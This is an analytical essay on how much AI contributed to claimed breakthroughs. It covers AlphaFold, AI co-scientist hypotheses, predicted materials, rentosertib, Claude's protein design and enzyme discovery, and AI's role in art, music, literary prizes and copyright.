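Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which mostly covers developments in 2025, describes a gap in many fields between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test. This gap affects how much a good hypothesis helps. Suppose a laboratory spends two months choosing a hypothesis and three years testing it. An AI that produces the same hypothesis in an afternoon shortens the project by about 5%. But if the laboratory would otherwise have spent three years testing a wrong hypothesis first, the AI saves those three years too. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing what the laboratory would have tested without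 the AI, and few laboratories record that.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

The program first looks up related proteins in other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often requires a matching change on the other. A neural network combines these clues with what it has learned from known structures. It predicts the position of each atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

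DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out. They came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. Biochemists had posed the question of how to predict a protein's shape decades before AlphaFold. AlphaFold supplied a hypothesis about each protein's shape, and other people tested it.

Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP collect protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, and research groups try to predict them. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone in the 2020 contest was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

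The structures in the contest were unpublished, so AlphaFold could not have copied them from its training data. Its competitors had the same sequences and the same public archive, so their scores are a fair guide to what the field could do without AlphaFold that year. But many of them also used neural networks, so the contest provides little evidence of what the field could have done without AI.

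One of the contest's assessors, Andrei Lupas of the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, came closer to seeing what would have happened without AI. His laboratory had failed for about ten years to determine a membrane protein's structure from its X-ray data. He told Nature in 2020 that with AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point, the team had the structure in half an hour. The people and the protein were the same before and after, and ten years of failure is good evidence that they would not have solved it that week without the prediction.

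It is harder to say how long the whole field would have needed. In the summer of 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington released RoseTTAFold, a program nearly as accurate as AlphaFold. However, the group had already heard DeepMind outline its method, so the gap of several months does not measure AlphaFold's head start.

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. AlphaFold's contribution is the least disputed of any in this field, largely because DeepMind claimed credit for only one step of the research and that step was tested independently. The contribution could therefore be judged without deciding whether the program was a scientist. AlphaFold also learned from protein structures that researchers had carefully deposited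 in an archive over fifty years. Stanford HAI observes that the clearest breakthroughs tend to come in fields with strong data infrastructure, and few fields have a comparable archive.

A prediction for any particular protein is still a hypothesis. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even parts the program had marked as highly reliable were sometimes wrong. Large-scale studies are needed to determine whether having so many predicted structures has sped up the rest of biology.

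### A hypothesis the laboratory already had

In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the Gemini model. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. A tournament of pairwise comparisons ranks the hypotheses, and further agents refine the best. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried the system on a question that his team had already answered in work not yet published.

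The question concerned pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which move from one bacterium to another. A cf-PICI can build a protein shell around its DNA but can't make the tail needed to get that DNA into a bacterium, so it has to take one from a virus. Each kind of tail works only on certain bacteria, yet nearly identical cf-PICIs turn up in quite different species. Penadés's team had found that the shells can attach to tails from many different viruses, which lets the same DNA enter many different hosts.

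Penadés gave the co-scientist the question and a page of background with references to earlier papers. Two days later it returned a ranked list of hypotheses, with his team's unpublished answer at the top. He told the BBC he was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not.

The BBC's headline, "AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years", compared the two days the AI took to produce a hypothesis with years of work that included the experiments showing it to be true. The AI contributed nothing to this discovery, because the team already had the answer. Penadés believes that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work. That is plausible, but he can recognise it as the best on the AI's list partly because he has done the experiments.

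Penadés's team had already published much of the answer. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist. The co-scientist had the team's 2023 paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. The magazine reported in March 2025 that the researchers had believed at the time that the shells could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. The remaining step was to drop this restriction, which had held the researchers back, and the system may have succeeded because it overlooked it.

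Penadés may also have guided the AI unintentionally. He already knew the answer, and therefore which facts belonged on the page of background, so his page could have been more useful than one he would have written five years earlier.

Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, used the co-scientist on an open question: which drugs might reduce scarring of the liver. He tested drugs against three targets the system suggested and two he picked himself. In liver tissue grown in the laboratory, drugs against two of the system's targets reduced scarring, while those against his own did not. This at least compares AI's choices with a person's, though five targets are far too few to show who chooses better. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the successful drugs were already well known to act against scarring, so the test is more relevant to the system's ability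 to choose targets than to its originality.

### Predicted and synthesised materials

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, and described this as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. GNoME generates candidates, for instance by replacing one element with another in a known crystal, and a neural network estimates the energy of each. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics checks the promising ones, and its results are used to train the network further. The energy determines whether a crystal counts as stable, which means that no combination of other known compounds with the same atoms would have lower energy.

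*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 381,000 of GNoME's 2.2 million crystals remained stable when also compared with one another. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them, which is reasonable evidence that the predictions are sensible. But those 736 cannot be credited to GNoME, because people made them without it.

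In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were trivial variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce to build anything from. The chemists also objected to calling the entries materials, since nobody had shown a use for them. The disagreement is mostly about what to count, because GNoME produced a very large number of hypotheses and the figure of 800 years is based on counting them as findings.

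The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was built to automate the synthesis of new materials. Its researchers chose compounds that calculations, including some by DeepMind, had predicted to be stable. A model trained on published recipes proposed how to make each one. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and an instrument recorded how the product scattered X-rays. Software then inferred from the pattern what the robots had made, and if a recipe had failed, it suggested another. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *Nature* that in 17 days the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of the 58 it attempted. Announcements of AI results often omit the number of attempts.

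Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. The main problem was the interpretation of the X-ray patterns. A powder's pattern can fit more than one structure, and the software's fits were often poor.

Many of the predicted crystals also had two metals in fixed, separate positions. In a hot furnace the atoms tend to mix at random over the same positions, and the quantum calculations did not account for this disorder. About two thirds of the supposed successes were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew, so the software would have misidentified them even if the robots had made a good powder each time.

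Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the samples more carefully and said that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The work still largely stands as a demonstration that robots can carry out syntheses day and night, but its claim about new materials does not survive the criticism. AI had taken part in nearly every step, including judging whether it had succeeded, and only specialists working by hand noticed the problem.

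### Rentosertib, a drug with human trial data

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and usually gets worse over several years. The company Insilico Medicine used one AI program to rank proteins that might drive the disease, based on data about patients' genes and on published research. The company then chose one of these proteins, TNIK. A second program generated molecules that might block it. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of these, and settled on the one now called rentosertib about 18 months after the project began.

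AI contributed to two steps, the choice of target and the design of the molecule. People gathered the patient data, made the compounds and ran the animal and human studies. Cancer researchers had already studied the target, TNIK, and made molecules that block it, so neither step started from nothing. Choosing TNIK as a target for lung scarring was more original than finding a way to block it.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Patients on the drug were about as likely to have a side effect as those on the placebo, though some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

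The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. In the 18 patients on the highest dose, this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres, while in the 17 on placebo it fell by 20.3. With so few patients, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 for placebo, so the two overlap considerably. The result justifies a larger and longer trial, but it cannot show that the drug slows the disease over years.

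The placebo group shows roughly what would have happened to the patients without rentosertib. Estimating what would have happened to the project without AI would require a similar team, with the same money and patient data, looking for a drug by ordinary means. Insilico took 18 months to complete stages that often take the industry several years, but projects differ in so many ways that this comparison can't isolate the software's effect. Even success in every trial wouldn't show whether chemists would have found an equally good drug without AI.

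### Proteins designed to bind

Some designs are much quicker to test than a drug. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target. Many medicines work by binding to a target, so designing a minibinder is a useful first step towards a drug, and a laboratory can measure directly whether it binds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude's designs bound to their targets, and on some targets they did better than designs by human experts.

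Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that designing a binder used to take protein engineers months per target. Specialised AI models had sped this up, but experts still spent days and often weeks running the models and sorting their output. Claude took over this work in sessions of up to 48 hours, choosing where on the target to bind, running existing open-source programs to design and fold the proteins, and picking the best candidates.

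Anthropic says it left the models to work on their own. But eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that the prompt ran to roughly 16,000 words and that Claude had up to 12,500 hours on specialised chips. A prompt of that length can contain a lot of expert guidance, even if nobody intervenes afterwards. Claude also relied on RFdiffusion, an AI program from Baker's group, so the project would still have used AI without Claude.

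The difference Claude made therefore depends on who was using it. An expert in protein design would have got binders anyway, some weeks later. A biologist who had the prompt and the computing power but had never run these programs might not have got them at all. People have to write the guidance only once, so the effort per user falls as more people use it.

### The enzyme system of September 2026

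Anthropic formed a molecular biology group in the spring of 2026 and announced its first result on 23 September. The company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses, and biologists have turned it into a gene-editing tool. Researchers first noticed it as a strange run of repeats in bacterial DNA.

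The staff gave Claude one brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents could search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Constantin (2026) describes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* how one agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents opened further tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours they gathered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins as possible partners for them, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

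The result came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, an AI agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it worked out how many copies of the pattern there were, checked whether they matched any system already known, and looked for earlier papers about them.

The pattern occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. A partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, lie beside the gene for the enzyme. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Its scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably have a function.

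Nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic's scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on these RNAs. ART also lacks the genes that accompany the repeats in CRISPR, so it resembles CRISPR only in layout.

#### How much of the search people directed

*Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) compares Anthropic's statements about human guidance, which don't quite agree. The announcement says that the scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited Claude with most of the discovery but not all of it. The technical report describes two phases. People took no part in the first, which ended with the reports, but in the second "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The announcement's wording fits the first phase but omits the direction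 people gave in the second.

Experts also chose the question. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, note that in bacteria these enzymes often have a partner protein and RNAs encoded beside them. Biologists therefore had good reason to search near the enzymes' genes. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He said such AI systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

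There is fairly good evidence that the agent noticed the repeats on its own. The brief asked for enzyme systems, and the agent came upon the repeats while following something else. Yoon and colleagues base their account on session transcripts. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, and they attribute the agent's behaviour to these signals. This makes it more likely that the agent saw the pattern in the data than that it recalled a description. Training may still have had some influence, since a model that had learned that such enzymes were interesting might look at them more closely.

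#### The work in Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in jumbo phages in 2022. The team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" but had not published its findings. According to Bot Mutiny, he told The New York Times that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year.

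The team had also used Claude for much of this work. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a Turkish report on the dispute, says the team used it regularly for three years. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. His worry resembles the one in the Navier–Stokes dispute, that a company's model may have learned from a rival's private sessions.

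Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. This reply is firmer than OpenAI's answer about Navier–Stokes, but it is compatible with most of what Mestre says. His work was unpublished, so his team could have seen the repeats first even if Anthropic is right about the literature.

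Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did. He told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same, but Recul reports that he finds it more plausible that people's knowledge and direction shaped the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he has nevertheless stopped using Claude.

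Giving the same brief and database to another company's model could help, provided that model was trained before September 2026 and had no internet access. It could not have learned from Mestre's Claude sessions or from Anthropic's announcement. If it also flagged the repeats, there would be little reason to suspect that Claude had needed his data. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the other model might be worse at reading DNA.

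Even if Claude learned nothing from Mestre, his account implies that Claude made less of a difference. Other specialists may also have been close. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." If Mestre's team was about to publish, AI made the pattern public only a few months sooner. The team had gone four years without publishing a paper, which suggests that publication could have taken longer, although drafts of a dissertation suggest that it would not have taken very long. The team also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, so it might have progressed more slowly without AI.

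#### Whether finding the pattern is the easy part

Many biologists cared less about who saw the pattern first than about how much seeing it mattered. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed a widely shared post that called seeing the pattern the easy part and argued that the real discovery is working out what such a system does.

The history of CRISPR supports this. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues reported the repeated DNA sequences in 1987. Twenty years passed before experiments showed that the repeats help bacteria resist viruses, and another five before researchers showed that the system could be directed to cut DNA at a chosen place. If the 1987 paper had appeared a few months later, the gene-editing tool would probably have arrived at about the same time.

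More recently, Feng Zhang's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also searched for unusual proteins and sorted them into groups with a language model trained on protein sequences. According to the McGovern Institute, one group stood out because its genes had regularly spaced repeats like those of CRISPR. The team found more than 20,000 such proteins, most of them in viruses that infect bacteria. It worked out that the repeats encode RNA guides and showed that some of the systems can cut DNA in human cells. Zhang called Anthropic's finding "genuinely intriguing", but research on ART has not yet reached the stage at which his team published.

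The best reply to the objection is that people can miss a pattern that is easy to recognise. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary search software finds only the features its programmers specified, while an expert can notice something unexpected but has no time to read the DNA surrounding 200,000 clusters of enzymes. On this view, AI helps by looking closely at more data than people have time to read. How much that speeds up biology depends on what laboratories can do with the leads. The agents filed 19 reports in less than a day, but Anthropic's scientists still have to find out what the system in one of them does.

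## Cases in the arts

Anthropic's scientists can test whether their enzyme system does anything, but no experiment can show whether a painting or a song is important, and critics may take decades to agree. A work might count as a breakthrough if it introduces a form that other artists take up, if it influences them for a long time, or if experts come to regard it as major. News about AI in the arts is usually about something quicker to establish, such as a prize, a sale or a chart position.

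Early success is an unreliable guide to influence. In 1901 the Swedish Academy gave the first Nobel Prize in Literature to the poet Sully Prudhomme, while Leo Tolstoy was still alive, and few people read Prudhomme today. Picasso painted *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, one of the most influential pictures of the twentieth century, in 1907, but the public did not see it until 1916. The best-known AI works date from 2018 or later, so it is too early to say much about their lasting influence, but there is more evidence about what AI contributed to them.

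### A portrait at auction

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, a blurred picture of a man in a dark coat, for $432,500. That was nearly 45 times the estimate, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Christie’s Is First to Sell Art Made by Artificial Intelligence*. The seller was Obvious, a group of three 25-year-olds in Paris. They had printed part of a formula used to train the AI program in place of a painter's signature.

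The program was a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The first generates images, and the second receives a mixture of these and real pictures and classifies each as real or generated. In this case the real pictures were about 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century. Whenever the second network classifies correctly, the first adjusts, until its images resemble portraits without copying any particular one.

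Obvious chose the training pictures, selected an image and printed it on canvas. Much of the code came from Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist who had put it online for anyone to use. Hugo Caselles-Dupré of Obvious conceded that the group had not changed a large percentage of the code, but said that making it work took a lot of effort. Fortune (2018) also quotes the artist Mario Klingemann, who said one could argue that Barrat had done "probably 90%" of the work. Klingemann's figure divides the work between Barrat and Obvious and does not measure the network's contribution.

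Obvious had encouraged people to attribute nearly all of the picture to the network. Artnome (2018), a website about digital art, asked Caselles-Dupré in an interview why the group had implied that machines did all the work when it knew this was untrue. A critic in The Art Newspaper was struck by the picture's "profound conservatism" and called it a digital print made with code that other artists had pioneered.

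On this evidence, the portrait was not much of an artistic breakthrough, but AI was a major cause of its sale. Three friends with no artistic training would hardly have sold an ordinary portrait at Christie's for that price. The buyer was probably paying for the story of how the picture was made, which was partly false.

### Three competitions

In August 2022 Jason Allen, who ran a games company in Colorado, won a first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair. His picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, shows robed figures in a hall with an enormous round window. He had entered it under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", after the program Midjourney, which turns written descriptions into images. The judges said afterwards that they had not known what Midjourney was, but would have given him the prize anyway.

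Allen later told the US Copyright Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times to arrive at the first version of the image. He then corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the image with another AI program. The count is Allen's own, and he declined to publish his prompts at the time.

Even an accurate count of prompts is hard to interpret. A prompt can be three words long or, as with Anthropic's protein designs, 16,000. The six-hundredth prompt may be a careful correction or just a request for another version. AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel* mentions a Chinese professor who produced a prize-winning AI novel with 66 prompts in three hours. Allen entered more than nine times as many prompts for a single picture, but he didn't necessarily contribute nine times as much. He may have been more particular, or Midjourney may have been worse at following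 instructions.

In 2023 the Berlin photographer Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with *The Electrician*, which looks like an old photograph of two women. He had made it with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and he turned down the prize. He said he had entered to find out whether competitions were ready for AI images, and that such images should not compete with photographs. The organisers replied that he had told them before the announcement that he had created the picture with AI, but they disagreed with him about how openly they had dealt with it.

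Eldagsen said he wrote prompts, had the program redraw parts of the picture and extend it past its edges, and relied throughout on his long experience as a photographer. He objected to calling the result a photograph.

A year later the photographer Miles Astray did the reverse, entering a real photograph of a flamingo with its head hidden behind its body in the AI category of another competition. It won the public vote and was placed by the jury, but the organisers disqualified it when he told them it was real. The juries in both photography competitions had to rely on entrants to tell them how the pictures were made, so their decisions are evidence that the pictures were good, but not of what AI contributed.

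### AI singers on the charts

In November 2025 "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. Hypebeast's *Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk," an AI-Generated Song* (2025) notes that the chart counts paid downloads, not streams or airplay. Few people still buy downloads, and Backstage Country's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025) cites estimates of about 3,000 sales. At a typical price of $1.29, one person could have bought that many for less than $4,000. There is no evidence that anyone did, but the chart position is a poor measure of how many people liked the song. Semancik (2025), in *Your new favorite band may be AI*, considers the position less remarkable than a place on the Hot 100, Billboard's main chart.

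Almost nothing is known about how people and AI divided the work on "Walk My Walk". The songwriting credit names Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, who is otherwise known mainly from another AI music project. He may have written all the lyrics, or he may have typed a one-sentence prompt and picked the best of a hundred generated songs.

Much more is known about Xania Monet, another AI singer who charted that year. Relix's *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart* calls her an outlier because Telisha Jones, the person behind the songs, has appeared in public and discussed them. Jones writes the lyrics, many of them from her own poems, and uses the program Suno to turn them into recordings. One song topped the R&B download chart, and Monet also appeared on broader Billboard charts, including Hot R&B Songs. Suno's contribution was probably large, because without it Jones would have needed a singer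 and musicians to turn her lyrics into songs.

By mid-November 2025, Billboard had counted at least seven AI or AI-assisted songs on its charts. FOX 29's *Walk My Walk* (2025) adds that there could be more, since Billboard can count only those it knows about. The Velvet Sundown, a band with more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify, did not acknowledge that AI helped compose and voice its music until listeners grew suspicious in the summer of 2025.

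### Rie Kudan's novel

In January 2024 Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's most prestigious award for newer writers, for a novel published in English as *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. The novel is about an architect in a Tokyo where people use AI for everything. Kudan said in her acceptance speech that "probably about 5% of the whole text" came directly from generative AI (The Japan Times, 2024).

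Kudan later explained that the 5% was a chatbot's replies to the narrator, which she had taken from ChatGPT. The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Author Who Won Award Using 2% ChatGPT* puts the amount at less than 2%. According to the publisher, the judges said that the use of AI had not been an issue and that the work was highly polished.

Kudan also told the broadcaster NHK that the novel "really started with chatGPT" and that she had made full use of it in conceiving the story, as The Japan Times (2025) reports. The 5% figure counts only sentences, so even if it is exactly right, it leaves out this contribution, which may have been ChatGPT's most important.

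The percentage nevertheless became a selling point. An advertising company decided in advance that a story should be 95% AI and invited Kudan to write it. She produced "Shadow Rain".

### The Beatles' "Now and Then"

In the late 1970s John Lennon recorded a song at home on a cassette, singing and playing the piano. He was killed in 1980, and in 1994 Yoko Ono gave the tape to Paul McCartney. The three surviving Beatles tried to finish the song in 1995 and gave up, partly because the tape had a loud hum and the voice and piano were mixed together, so turning up one also turned up the other.

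For the 2021 documentary series *Get Back*, director Peter Jackson's team developed software that could separate sounds recorded together. Such programs learn from many examples what voices and instruments sound like, then estimate how much of the sound at each moment and pitch belongs to the voice. In 2022, the team used the software to separate Lennon's voice from the piano on his tape.

McCartney and Ringo Starr then recorded new parts. They added strings, some backing vocals from Beatles records of the 1960s, and guitar that George Harrison had played in 1995, six years before his death. The song came out in November 2023, reached number one in Britain and won a Grammy in 2025. When McCartney first mentioned AI, some fans feared that a computer was imitating Lennon. McCartney replied that nothing in the song was artificially created.

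### Measures of AI's share

Counting words seems the most objective way to measure AI's share, and by that measure its share of Kudan's novel is 5% or less. For "Now and Then", the nearest equivalent is to measure how much of the sound AI generated. By McCartney's account, it generated none. But the software processed all of Lennon's lead vocal, so one could also say that AI was involved in most of the song.

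Measuring AI's share in hours gives a low figure for both works. ChatGPT writes a reply in seconds. In a short film about the song, McCartney recalled that separating the voice took "a few seconds", though he was unsure of the exact time. Engineers had spent years developing both programs, and it isn't obvious how much of that time to include. Hours are also misleading because people need to spend less time on a work when a program does more of it, so an AI novel that took three hours may owe much more to AI than one that took three years.

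One could instead count decisions. Kudan decided what the narrator would ask the chatbot, which replies to keep and what everyone else would say. But ChatGPT had some part in the idea for the story, which affected all the later decisions. The software used on "Now and Then" made no artistic decisions. People decided to finish the song, drop a passage from Lennon's version and add the strings.

The last measure is what the audience values. The Akutagawa judges praised the novel's polish, and the chatbot's lines probably added little to that beyond sounding like a chatbot. Fans of "Now and Then" mainly wanted to hear Lennon, and the software made his voice usable. By this measure AI contributed more to the song than to the novel, even though it generated nothing in the song. It contributed more to the novel if one counts generated material or decisions. Experiments with readers and listeners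 can directly test what audiences value.

None of these measures gives the difference AI made, but there is fairly good evidence that it mattered for "Now and Then". The Beatles had the same tape in 1995 and could not finish the song. They finished two other Lennon demos in that period, "Free as a Bird" and "Real Love", so the poor recording of "Now and Then" was probably a large part of the problem. By 2022 other programs could also separate voices from instruments, so Jackson's software may not have been essential, but some AI program probably was.

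The evidence that the novel depended on AI is much weaker. Kudan could surely have written a chatbot's replies herself, and even she can only guess whether she would have thought of the story without ChatGPT.

Occasionally someone who made a work says what they would have done without AI. In January 2025 Dávid Jancsó, who edited the film *The Brutalist*, told RedShark News that he had used an AI voice program to correct Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's pronunciation of Hungarian. Rerecording the lines had not worked. He said he could have corrected them by hand with ordinary sound software, but it would have taken far too long because there was so much Hungarian dialogue. AI therefore mainly saved time. Most of Brody's lines are in English, so the program can't account for much of the performance that won him an Oscar that March.

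### Accusations of hidden use in 2026

Kudan and Jancsó volunteered that they had used AI, but the writers in the most prominent literary cases of 2026 denied using it. The dispute in those cases was therefore about whether AI had contributed anything at all.

Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born writer in Quebec, won a French prize for novels on 21 September with *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying"). The book was also on the first list for the Prix Goncourt, the most prestigious award in French literature. An anonymous social media account then alleged that AI had written excerpts of the book "almost entirely" (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026, *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author*). The account relied on Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

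The Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its list on 25 September. *Quebec author dropped from Goncourt amid AI, plagiarism allegations* (Glorieux, 2026) reports that the academy cited several analyses by researchers and journalists, as well as allegations of plagiarism in Orélien's earlier work. Its president, Philippe Claudel, defended the decision in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), saying that every detector had pointed to the same conclusion. Their agreement is less conclusive than it sounds, because detectors that look for similar features of style can make the same mistakes.

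*Utilisation de l'IA* (Fragasso-Marquis, 2026) reports that in mid-October Orélien's Quebec publisher, Boréal, still said it had no proof that he had used AI. A week later it did, after independent experts found tags from AI tools in the metadata of his working files (the information that programs store in a file about how it was made). Boréal announced that it would not reprint the novel or publish him again. *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (Chauvin, 2026) adds that Orélien, who had said he began the book in 2017, could not produce any drafts from before the autumn of 2025.

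The tags contradict Orélien's assurance to Boréal that he never used AI, but Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, notes that they don't show what the AI did. It may have corrected his spelling or written whole chapters. If it did write most of the book, the prize would be fairly strong evidence of what AI can do, because the jury presumably judged the novel as a person's work. When AI use is hidden, the jury can't be prejudiced for or against it, but nobody will say what the AI contributed.

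Two other prize-winners kept their awards after investigations. In May Jamir Nazir of Trinidad won the Caribbean round of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", and readers accused him of using AI. The organisers reviewed the regional winners' drafts, timestamped documents and notes. They concluded that none of the writers had used AI and named Nazir the overall winner, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

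In October *The Atlantic* reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", for which the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza had won the Caine Prize for African Writing. The Caine Prize had a forensic investigator examine Kundizeza's drafts, and it interviewed him, the judges and the story's first publisher. Kundizeza had saved four Word documents, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence of AI use.

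In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), *The Atlantic* defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as entirely human. This check is reasonable because it shows that the program does not routinely flag Caine Prize stories. But most of those stories date from before ChatGPT, and people who now read a great deal of AI text may have begun to write a little like it. The drafts can't rule out that Kundizeza copied sentences from another screen, but together with the interviews, they are more direct evidence of how he worked than a score based only on the finished story. If the reviews were right, AI contributed nothing to either story.

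Other cases are still unresolved. In March the publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after a Pangram test suggested that 78% of it was AI-generated. Ballard denies using AI and says an editor was responsible for the suspicious passages, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. If she is right, a novel can contain a lot of AI text that its author did not ask for.

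Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Dallas, lost a book deal worth more than $2 million after an editor accused him of using AI for parts of a novel (KERA News, *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*, 2026). SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) says that he cited dated drafts and messages in his defence, but his agents said they could no longer substantiate what he had told them. The agents did not say that AI had written the book.

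Readers could tell without a detector that AI had been used in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about AI. According to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026), they found citations to sources that a chatbot had made up.

### Copyright law as a test of human contribution

American copyright protects only what a human author has created. When someone applies to register a work made partly with AI, the US Copyright Office therefore has to decide which parts, if any, a human created.

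The US Copyright Office explained its approach in a report of January 2025. Artists do not lose copyright by using AI as a tool. A person can also own what they visibly contributed to an AI image, such as a drawing they fed into the program, or the way they selected, arranged or altered its output. But the office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give the user enough control over the result to count as its author.

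The report illustrates this with a picture of a cat. The prompt specified a cat with glasses, in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The program included all of these, but it also set the cat's breed, size, colouring and pose, and added a human hand that nobody had requested. In the office's view, the prompt conveyed ideas and the program determined how they were expressed. Rewriting the prompt many times does not change this, because each attempt is like another roll of the dice.

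Allen disputes that reasoning. He says he used his 624 prompts to adjust the scene, choose what to emphasise and set the tone of the picture. The office was willing to consider his own Photoshop edits if he gave up any claim to what Midjourney had generated. He refused, and the office rejected his application in 2023. He then sued, and in August 2025 he asked a federal court in Colorado to rule in his favour without a trial. In January 2026 the government asked for the same kind of ruling in its own favour, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* lists no later filings, and the court does not appear to have ruled.

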